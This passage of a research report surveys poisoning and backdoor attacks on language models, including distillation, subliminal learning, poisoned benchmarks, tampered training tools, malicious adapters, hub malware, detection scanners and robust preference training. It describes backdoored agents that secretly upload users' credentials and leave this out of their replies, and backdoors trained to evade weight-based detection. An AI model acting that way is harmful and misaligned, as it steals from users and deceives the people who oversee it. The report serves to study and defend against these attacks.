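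Rehearsal would be most useful against another customer who fine-tunes the same model on data the attacker can already reach, such as the company with the support forum, since rehearsal doesn't provide that access. If the company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the attacker can rehearse on a downloaded copy without a provider monitoring it.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. OpenAI recommends distillation to customers who want a cheap model for a particular task. The customer collects a large model's best answers and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so access to a public API is enough.

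In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. China denies the accusation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between three Chinese laboratories and Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

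The agencies say that DeepSeek used such data to train R1, which later generated some of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. If they are right, Olmo 3, an open American model, was trained partly on the output of a Chinese model that was trained on the output of closed American ones. Poison in one of those closed models could in principle have passed to R1 and then to Olmo 3.

A student model can pick up a poisoned teacher's flaw most simply by direct imitation. Suppose a poisoned teacher recommends insecure code for one library. The flaw enters the student's training data whenever the developer asks the teacher about that library. If one in 50,000 of 16 million exchanges concerned the library, and the teacher gave the flawed answer each time, the student would train on 320 bad examples. Several of the backdoors in fine-tuning experiments needed fewer, but nobody has shown that 320 would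 be enough for this one.

A provider could also poison its own answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise that providers can alter their responses to confirmed malicious distillers without notifying them. A provider that does this to make the student model worse is poisoning that model's training data, at least if poisoning is defined by intent, even if it does so to protect its own work. The accused companies also reach American models through unofficial proxies, whose operators could change the answers on the way, though this is not a recorded attack.

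### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can scan a teacher model's answers for insecure code, but some traits may pass to a student model through data that doesn't appear to contain them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. The effect appeared reliably when they trained GPT-4o and models in the GPT-4.1 family through OpenAI's API.

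The teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning they started from the same trained parameters. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Owls* that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. One proposed reason is that a model's parameters link apparently unrelated outputs, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student with the same parameters has the same links, so learning to produce those numbers makes "owl" more likely too. A different model would link those numbers to different outputs.

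Because of this condition, subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer traits between the models of rival companies that pretrain their own. It is more relevant to a developer that uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base model.

The effect can also be fragile. In the open-weight models that Nief and colleagues tested, it disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters instead of training a small adapter. It also depended on the instruction placed before each conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when there was none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish how its API trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies to the GPT results.

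Even so, models can pass on traits other than a fondness for animals in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Here the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which give it much more information than the text alone. In another test, training on only the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

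A related attack does not require the teacher and student to share a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model, Google's Gemma-3, to feel positive about a chosen person, country or religion while answering ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that detectably referred to or favoured the target. Student models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. When asked for a favourite after training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74%, and a newer Gemma model only 6%. Models trained on clean data never named him.

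The answers were in words, so they could contain faint hints that number lists cannot. Some answers in the pro-British data mentioned "bin liners" or addressed the reader as "love". A stricter filter removed those examples, but the preference still passed to the student. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between writing styles and topics.

This effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, unlike the backdoors for which the number mattered most. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who can add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset would therefore struggle to produce the effect. A teacher could do so much more easily, because it may generate the student's entire fine-tuning dataset. The experiments planted preferences and did not test whether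 a student would learn to write worse code, so they are good evidence of hidden bias in distillation but only weak evidence about the running example.

### How much exposure an API adds

An API that only answers questions adds very little poisoning risk for the company's own users if the company never trains on its traffic. At most, it lets attackers check whether poison they planted elsewhere has worked, which might save them some effort.

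Fine-tuning APIs add further risk, but more clearly of misuse than of poisoning. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that 10 examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. It argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This argument is strong for misuse, because a customer could get a closed model to help with harmful requests. It is much weaker for poisoning, because the customer who removes the safeguards is also the one who receives the altered copy.

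Developers who train on an API's answers have more reason to worry about poisoning than the API's provider. They can read every answer they collect, but they can't inspect the data used to train the API's model, and reading the answers may not reveal what their own model will learn from them. Even a developer that excludes all public web pages and user feedback from its own pipeline has this problem if it buys synthetic data generated by someone else's model.

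## Open-source models, datasets and tools

Only some open-source practices let an attacker change a model. An attacker can submit poisoned data to a project that accepts contributions. If a project only publishes its data or weights (the trained parameters), outsiders can study them but cannot change the originals. However, anyone who builds on a published dataset, training tool or model relies on its publisher not to have tampered with it, much as a developer who trains on the answers of another company's model relies on that company.

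| Practice | What an attacker gains | Whose model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting contributed data | Write access | The project's |
| Publishing training data | Knowledge of what the model trained on | Nobody's |
| Publishing weights | Knowledge, and a copy to test, alter and republish | Nobody's, unless they use an altered copy |
| Training on a downloaded dataset | Write access, if the attacker published it | The downloader's |
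| Using a downloaded training tool | Control over the training, if the attacker tampered with the tool | The downloader's |
| Using a downloaded adapter or agent | Control over the finished parameters, if the attacker made it | The downloader's |

Companies with closed models also build on shared material. Anthropic, for example, uses datasets from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models and data. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset could therefore reach closed pipelines too.

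### Datasets that raise a developer's scores

Anyone can publish a poisoned dataset, but it has no effect until a developer chooses to train on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied BenchDoor, an attack that tempts developers with data that improves a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The same data also plants a backdoor in the model.

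In the simplest version, the attacker poisons a training set and leaves the benchmark unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three training sets in which 2% to 10% of the examples were poisoned. Benchmark scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the planted behaviour appeared on 92% to 100% of triggered test inputs. In one task, the model labelled any text about AI as negative. In another, it refused harmless requests about subjects such as preventing overdoses.

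These gains may overstate how much the poisoned data would tempt developers. In two of the three tasks, the researchers compared the poisoned model with one that had received no extra fine-tuning, and a clean dataset for the same task would probably have raised the score too. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain was only 2 to 4 points. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether developers would adopt the data, and they ran each configuration only once.

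Some developers train on a benchmark's test questions, or on rewritten versions of them, to improve their ranking. An attacker who controls the benchmark can poison those questions. The researchers had another model rewrite the poisoned questions and then removed any that still closely resembled the originals. When a model was trained on the remaining questions, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

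Poison can survive rewriting, depending on its trigger. Rewriting always removed rare strings of characters and almost always removed invisible characters, but triggers that were part of the subject or the answer format remained in at least 99.5% of the examples. The trigger in the running example is the name of a software library, which a rewritten question about that library would usually have to keep. Developers who have a model paraphrase web text before training on it, as Olmo 3's did with Reddit posts, therefore can't count on paraphrasing to remove the poison.

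Two existing filters also missed most of the poison. One flags awkward wording, but the poisoned questions read more smoothly than the clean ones. The other flags answers that are hard for the model to learn, but the poisoned answers were easier. A filter that flagged unusually easy examples might have done better, though an attacker who knew about it could adapt. BenchDoor was much weaker with DPO, where the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

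Wu, Hong and colleagues did not try to plant insecure code, but they cite work by Roesner and Kohno, who used poisoned benchmarks to make coding agents produce vulnerable programs. That attack changed the agents' instructions and the software around the model, and involved no training.

### Tampered training tools

Few developers write their own software for RLHF. By January 2025, people had downloaded TRL, a free library for this purpose, more than 8 million times. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) examines what a tampered version of such a tool could do. The tampered tool searches the user's preference data for examples on a topic the attacker cares about and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in them. If the data doesn't concern that topic, the tool works normally. Users could check every label in their dataset and still train on false ones,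 because the tool changes the labels afterwards.

Entezami and Naseh targeted hate speech, using 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained it. Flipping the labels on that quarter cut one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither was good to begin with. They then trained three versions of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters. An untampered reward model generally gave the resulting chatbots' answers lower scores, though this varied with model size. They did not report how much hate speech the chatbots wrote.

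The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tool can corrupt preference data without the user noticing, but weak evidence about how much harm this would do to a modern chatbot. It may also understate what the tool's author could do, because software that runs the training could add its own examples or alter the finished parameters. That would give the author nearly as much power as someone who trains the model themselves.

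Anyone can read the code of an open-source library, and a routine that swaps labels would be hard to explain if somebody found it. A brief takeover of the library seems more plausible. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a training library, for 42 minutes that spring. Their version stole passwords and other credentials, and the article mentions no change to anybody's training. The attack shows that criminals can get code into tools that AI developers install automatically, but nobody appears to have used that access to poison a model.

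### Adapters from strangers

Many people download an adapter to specialise an open-weight model in a field such as medicine. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) showed that a malicious adapter can plant a backdoor in the model that loads it. They tested LLaMA models with up to 33 billion parameters and ChatGLM2, a Chinese model with 6 billion, all from 2023.

In a medical adapter for ChatGLM2, 100 poisoned examples (1% of the training data) made the model recommend an invented company's drug in more than 92.5% of its answers to questions containing a trigger. In another test, an adapter made a 33-billion-parameter agent download and run the researchers' script when a user asked it to install a popular code editor. The best version of the attack worked on 86 of 100 rewordings of the request. The researchers trained the adapter on a single consumer graphics card.

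An attacker also needs people to download the adapter. One of the researchers' methods merged a poisoned adapter with a popular clean one, keeping the features that had made the clean one popular. Thirty volunteers compared ordinary answers from poisoned and clean models. They rated the poisoned models' answers slightly better on average and could barely tell which models were poisoned.

Merging can also weaken an attack. When the researchers merged simpler poisoned adapters with other people's clean ones, the attack's success rate often fell to nearly zero. Attacks using adapters built for merging still succeeded about 80% to 100% of the time. A user who merges several adapters might therefore disable a crude backdoor by accident, but not one designed to survive merging.

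These attackers trained the adapters themselves, so the experiments show what a publisher can do to users, not what an outsider can do to an honest project. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its recommendation, searched a platform that records vulnerabilities, where they found no reports of backdoored adapters.

### Agents that conceal what they do

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it runs commands on its user's computer. In *SilentCall*, the attacker publishes a useful open-weight agent that behaves properly until the computer's date reaches 2026. From then on, it does what the user asks but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers planted this behaviour in versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

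In those tests the agents never mentioned the upload in their replies. When the researchers showed the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models the same command and its result, the models mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations without changing the replies, and the agents learned to leave it out even though they were not rewarded for secrecy.

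The researchers trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. It took at least 750 poisoned examples, even in runs where they made up nearly half of the data. Near that threshold, the results depended partly on chance. Four runs on the same amounts of data produced success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

That minimum would hinder an outsider who contributes to someone else's dataset, but it hardly affects a publisher who writes the whole dataset. The publisher still has a reason to limit the share of poisoned examples. When they outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored agents also uploaded credentials on more than 2% of ordinary requests, which would make the attack much easier to notice.

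The researchers also built a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier flags suspicious commands, and a larger model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, or about 17 in every 1,000.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence that the monitor works, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload. The false-alarm rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were varied. The monitor would also help little in the running example, since an agent can write insecure code into a file without issuing a command that looks dangerous.

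### Malware in model files

A model consists of parameters and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code, which is ordinary malware, from poisoning the parameters. Malware in a model file attacks the computer that opens the file, while a poisoned model gives harmful answers or takes harmful actions when somebody uses it. News reports about "backdoored" models often describe malware rather than poisoning.

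Criminals have uploaded malware to model hubs. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports models that opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* describes an upload that was disguised as OpenAI's and stole data. According to The Next Web, the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious features in about 51,700, or 1.3%. Many of these are probably not attacks, since the count includes models that were only suspicious.

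ClawHub, a registry of add-on skills for AI agents, had 2,857 entries, of which 341 were malicious. The malicious skills stole credentials or gave attackers remote access. They changed what an agent did by supplying it with harmful software, not by training it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems, starting with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that processed it to run code on one of the company's machines. The agent took credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, but an intruder who altered a public model could distribute poisoned parameters under a trusted developer's name.

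None of these incidents involved a confirmed case of poisoned behaviour in a published model. That is only mildly reassuring, because malware is much easier to find than poisoned behaviour. A scanner can recognise code that opens a network connection, but a model with an unknown trigger can pass ordinary tests. The incidents are better evidence that criminals see model hubs as a good way to reach victims, and that people download files from publishers they haven't checked.

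### Why published weights could help an attacker

Anyone can alter a model with published weights and release the copy. *SilentCall* points out that people quickly repackage new models in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers, and that many users run these instead of the original. Somebody who added a backdoor while compressing a model could reach those users without access to the original developer. They might not need poisoned data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes planting triggered behaviour by directly changing a small number of the released parameters.

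Attackers can also practice on a downloaded copy of the model, where no provider is monitoring them. If the project publishes its training data as well, attackers can see what kinds of pages passed its filters and write similar ones.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it the way OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer who found a backdoor in an open-weight model could publish a corrected version and a warning, but the old copies would remain on other people's computers, along with any models built from them.

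### What outsiders can inspect

The argument that openness reduces risk depends on people using the access they have. If Olmo 3 recommended insecure code for one library, anyone could search its published training data for the flawed lines or for pages about the library. They could then retrain a model without the matching documents to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining would be feasible for fine-tuning data, but only a few organisations could afford to repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens. A search for the exact code could also miss the cause, because text that only describes a behaviour can teach it to a model too.

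Most open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, are released without their training data, so outsiders have to look for backdoors in the parameters. Microsoft's scanner does this without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts these fragments and tests whether any dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because an approximate one often activates the backdoor.

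*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with a million models, even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms.

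The scanner is less reliable for the attack in the running example because insecure code takes a different form in every answer. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may also be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested just the step of sampling text from the model, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it.

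*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's parameters with those of its base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning has changed the model's response to it. In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then designed an attack that penalised the pattern the method detects during training. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time.

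Small models may also make this kind of analysis look better than it is. Khilar cites a method for judging adapters by their parameters that ranked poisoned adapters above clean ones 100% of the time on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65% of the time on models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50% in either case. After a research programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2019, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) similarly reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that analysing parameters was fast but became much less effective on large models. They also reported that searching for the trigger worked better but took more computation, and that nobody had found a way to guarantee a backdoor's complete removal.

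Published weights also let researchers practise on known backdoors. During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how the model recognises the phrase in its early layers.

Theoretical work suggests that inspection should help more against poisoned data than against altered parameters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a rule for recognising triggers purely through the labels on training examples. If the model learned the rule from 500 examples, a defender with 500 similar examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too complicated to learn from examples.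 Tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. However, the proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which are difficult to get.

Someone who writes the parameters directly faces no such limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defined a backdoor as undetectable if nobody can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that such backdoors are possible in one class of networks, even when the inspector has all the parameters. These networks are simpler than language models, so the proof doesn't establish that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot. But it does mean that publishing a model's weights can't guarantee that outsiders can find every backdoor in them.

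### A small firm's choice

Suppose a software firm with ten employees wants a coding assistant. It can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one through an API. An attacker wants the assistant to write insecure code for a library the firm uses.

If an attacker has planted flawed code on web pages, it matters little whether the firm chooses an open-weight or a closed model, because developers of both train on crawled pages and the firm can't tell which developers filtered out the attacker's pages. The firm could scan a downloaded model, but it probably has no specialist to do so, and current scanners have difficulty detecting insecure code. Published weights help the firm mainly if somebody else has already examined the model and reported what they found, which is much more likely for a well-known model.

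The firm can avoid an attacker's altered copy by using the closed model, or by downloading an open-weight model from its original developer and checking the file's hash against one the developer has published. Checking the name isn't enough. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face that attackers could exploit systems that fetch models by name alone. A compressed copy or an adapter from an unknown account is the riskiest option, because its publisher may have changed anything and perhaps nobody has checked it.

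A downloaded model also stays the same until the firm replaces it, so votes that attackers cast after the download can't affect it. The closed model may change every few months, possibly after training on users' feedback. But if someone discovers a backdoor, the closed model's provider can fix it for all its customers at once, while the small firm might never learn that its copy was poisoned.

For this firm, an unmodified model from a well-known developer probably carries little more poisoning risk than a closed one. The evidence against strangers' adapters and altered copies is stronger, because the experiments show that these can carry backdoors ordinary users won't notice. A larger company with its own security team would have more reason to prefer the open-weight model, since it could run the scans itself and compare the model with clean versions, although a clean result wouldn't prove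 that the model was safe.

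## Defences, and which settings can use them

A model developer has more ways to stop poisoning than a firm that only uses the model, because the developer handles the data first. It can exclude suspicious material before training, limit the influence of false labels during training, or catch the planted behaviour before full release. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all of these defences.

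### Records, filters and reviewers

OWASP recommends that developers record where each piece of data came from and how they changed it, keep old versions of their datasets, and vet the companies that sell them data. These records are useful once somebody has found a problem, though they can't show that a page is malicious. Suppose a researcher discovers that a coding assistant recommends flawed code for one software library, and the developer traces the flaw to a tutorial. With good records, the developer can find everything else from the same site and remove it before training the next model.

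Keeping records of user feedback is harder if a company separates the feedback from users' identities to protect their privacy, as Anthropic does. A company could instead group each person's ratings under a random code, without storing a name with them.

OWASP also suggests storing user-supplied information in a database that the model consults, so that developers can correct it without retraining. Deleting a false entry takes effect immediately. But the model reads users' text while it answers, so an attacker could try prompt injection instead.

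Filters are meant to remove poisoned data before training. *SAFER* (2025) lists several methods for cleaning preference data, but notes that the label-flipping attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues got past conventional defences. Its own method uses a reward model's internal features to find the comparisons that matter most, which could help a reviewer decide what to read first.

Baumgärtner and colleagues planted answers that praised or criticised a company, and these were hard to filter out because they closely resembled the good answers they were made from. Testing the reward model didn't expose the attack either, because its accuracy on ordinary comparisons from Anthropic's dataset was 71.8% with or without the poison. Filters that judge each example on its own can also miss attacks, since Clarke and colleagues showed that harmless-looking data can plant a backdoor when clean data surrounds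 it.

Another defence is to review contributors. A company can check who its paid annotators are, and an open-source project can have a maintainer approve each contribution. This takes staff or volunteer time, and it doesn't cover text from web pages, because their authors don't apply to contribute.

### What 50 accounts cost

A developer that can't tell good ratings from bad ones can still limit how many it accepts from each account. Suppose an attack needs 250 rated examples, slightly more than the 200 that Hillel and colleagues used to plant insecure code. If the developer accepts at most five examples per account in each update, the attacker needs 50 accounts.

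*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the price of such an attack. The paper concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better, but the same arithmetic applies to votes used for training:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + one-off costs

Here N is the number of votes, m is the cap on each account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without a cap, one account is enough.

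Fake accounts are cheap, even though many platforms require a new user to enter a code sent by text message, because vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive one. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price per verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. Fifty verifications would cost $13, $5 and about $247 respectively. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked only 21% of the time, and another's more than 90%. At 21%, an attacker would need about 238 attempts to get fifty American accounts, which would cost $62 if the vendor charged for failures.

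Even that may overstate the price for a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people can generally open an account and use ChatGPT without verifying a phone number. OpenAI requires verification for a customer's first API key and rejects numbers from internet phone services. Each number can be used for up to three verifications, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, so 50 accounts with API keys would take 17 numbers. OpenAI therefore applies the stricter check to API traffic, which it doesn't train on by default, while the ratings it may train on can come from accounts without a verified number.

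Lowering the cap to one example would raise the American price to only $65. The cap has to cover a period of time as well as a single update. Otherwise, if a company updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, one account could cast 250 votes over 50 updates, which would take a little over ten days.

### How coordination might show

A per-account cap forces the attacker to coordinate many accounts, which may leave traces. For example, fifty accounts might all appear in the same week, ask about the same obscure library and reject the same secure code. Members of a programming class might show the same pattern, although they would probably ask about other things too.

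*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a statistical test for detecting suspicious voters. The operator uses past data to estimate how honest people vote, calculates how improbable an account's votes would be if it were honest, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters cast votes at least that improbable. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but it failed against those who voted according to the public ranking, unless the operator published a slightly falsified version of that ranking.

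A chatbot company has no public ranking for attackers to copy, but it has far more users. With a million honest accounts, a test with a 1% threshold would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them, along with at most 50 attackers. A cap on votes also weakens this kind of test, because five votes provide much less evidence about a person than 500. The company would need to look for suspicious groups as well as suspicious individuals.

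Social networks have had trouble with fake accounts even though much of the activity on them is public. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, bought fake engagement from commercial services for a 2024 experiment. Most platforms struggled to remove the fake accounts, and X, which had made good progress, removed half of those identified. If a chatbot company removed half of an attacker's accounts before their votes counted, the attacker would need 100 accounts to be left with 50, for about $26 at the American price.

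### When a cap silences honest people

Caps and filters can also remove the votes a developer most needs. Suppose 30 security engineers use a library every day and each rates 40 coding answers, while another 970 people rate two each. The engineers always prefer secure code, but 60% of the other votes favour an insecure version because it is shorter.

| | Engineers' votes | Other votes | Share favouring secure code |
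|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,200 | 1,940 | 63% |
| Five votes per account | 150 | 1,940 | 44% |

The cap has made the insecure code the majority's choice even without an attacker. A developer could avoid this by giving known experts a higher limit, but it would then have to verify their expertise, and an attacker would gain more by impersonating an expert.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) suggests a filter that discards a vote when it contradicts a strong historical pattern. The filter helps when an attacker has several accounts, because tests of individual users are then weaker. If the same rule were applied to training data, it would discard the first honest votes against a flaw that everyone else had missed. The paper concludes that it is difficult to defend thoroughly against rigged votes.

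Feedback that differs from the majority's isn't always wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people's judgements vary with culture and expertise, and that some questions may have no single correct preference. One user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. A filter that treats every unusual preference as noise will make the chatbot more useful to the majority but less useful to everyone else.

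### A training method that expects false labels

A developer can change the training method so that an attacker's false labels do less damage, instead of looking for those labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build such a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, basing it on the calculation in their earlier work on attacking DPO.

In the simplified chatbot they study, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount, so the developer can calculate in advance how much damage it could do:

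s = β · ‖ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)‖

Here ψ again lists an answer's features. The score s is large when the two answers are very different. Swapping their labels doesn't change s, so an attacker who only flips labels can't lower a comparison's score to hide it.

The defence, called Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. For a dataset of N comparisons, the researchers prove that the gradient differs from the one in clean training by at most

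B + K · δ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score left after trimming, and B is the error caused by throwing away honest data. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps the high-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest have scores of at most 1. An attacker who flips 50 labels could shift the ordinary DPO gradient by up to 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.1. Trimming the top 50 limits the attacker's effect to 50/950, or about 0.053. But the paper's general limit on B is (50 × 1 + 50 × 2)/1,000 = 0.15, which brings the total to about 0.2, twice the worst case with no defence. B could be far smaller in practice if the discarded comparisons would have affected training in much the same way as the others. The formula limits the total error but doesn't guarantee that trimming is better than no defence.

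To get from single training steps to the finished model, the proof also assumes that training stays within a distance R of its starting point. The final parameters then differ from the clean ones by at most the gradient limit divided by μ, which measures how strongly the loss pulls the parameters towards one solution. Because μ may be tiny, the researchers add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the start. This changes the limit to

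(gradient limit + λR)/(μ + λ)

The penalty reduces the attacker's influence but also limits learning from honest data. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the actual number of flips.

In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they call a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the cleanly trained model's choices and every other model's, so lower is better. In the column without an attack, trimming removes nothing because the developer is assumed to know that there are no false labels.

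| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO, designed for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

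Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. In the targeted attack, which steered the model towards a particular result, trimming removed only 42% of the false labels. It did worse than no defence because it also discarded honest comparisons that could have counteracted the remaining false labels. The penalty provided most of the improvement against this attack, and WDPO did slightly better still.

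rDPO was the best method against random errors and the worst against targeted ones. Fu and colleagues had found that it gave almost no protection against a backdoor, and this result is a stronger warning that tolerance of honest mistakes can make a deliberate attack more harmful.

An outsider would struggle to flip 30% of a large dataset. In smaller tests on three datasets, Yang and colleagues varied the share of targeted flips. At 20%, trimming with the penalty roughly halved the divergence on the Reddit data, from 0.076 to 0.038. At 5%, trimming with the penalty doubled the divergence, from 0.015 to 0.030, so the defence did more harm than the attack. A developer who expects few false labels therefore has little reason to use this defence.

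The proof doesn't cover real language models, in which the effect of a flip changes during training. Trimming with the penalty also did better in a preliminary test with a very small neural network when 30% of the labels were false. None of the tests used a trigger.

### A guarantee with a budget

Companies that collect feedback continuously have no finished dataset to trim. For this setting, Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that a model can still learn nearly the best behaviour if an attacker flips at most C of the m human comparisons collected for each item and the developer knows C. They point out that no algorithm can help if there is no limit on the flips.

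Their method compares each item with a fixed reference m times and records the share of comparisons it wins, w. It then raises that share to

w + (1 − w) · C/(C + m)

The correction keeps the model trying options that an attacker may have voted down. If the attacker flips C = 10 of m = 100 votes, an item that honest people prefer 80% of the time might score 70% after the attack and 72.7% after the correction. The correction is small, and most of the protection comes from collecting so many votes that C flips hardly change the score.

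The researchers tested this with a simulated agent moving around a grid of 121 squares. Under attack, the agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an ordinary method with no attacker. However, the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons per item, and the attacker could flip only about 5 million of them, fewer than one in a million. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can flip a much larger share.

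Chatbots make the requirement even harder to meet. Two users rarely receive exactly the same answer, so an answer may get only one rating. If that rating is false, the attacker controls all the evidence about the answer.

### False labels on a single topic

Both guarantees become less useful when an attacker concentrates on one subject. The budget for continuous feedback is counted per item, so 200 false votes spread over 200 items use only one flip of each item's budget. If all 200 votes go to a single item, they exceed any budget below 200 and the guarantee no longer applies.

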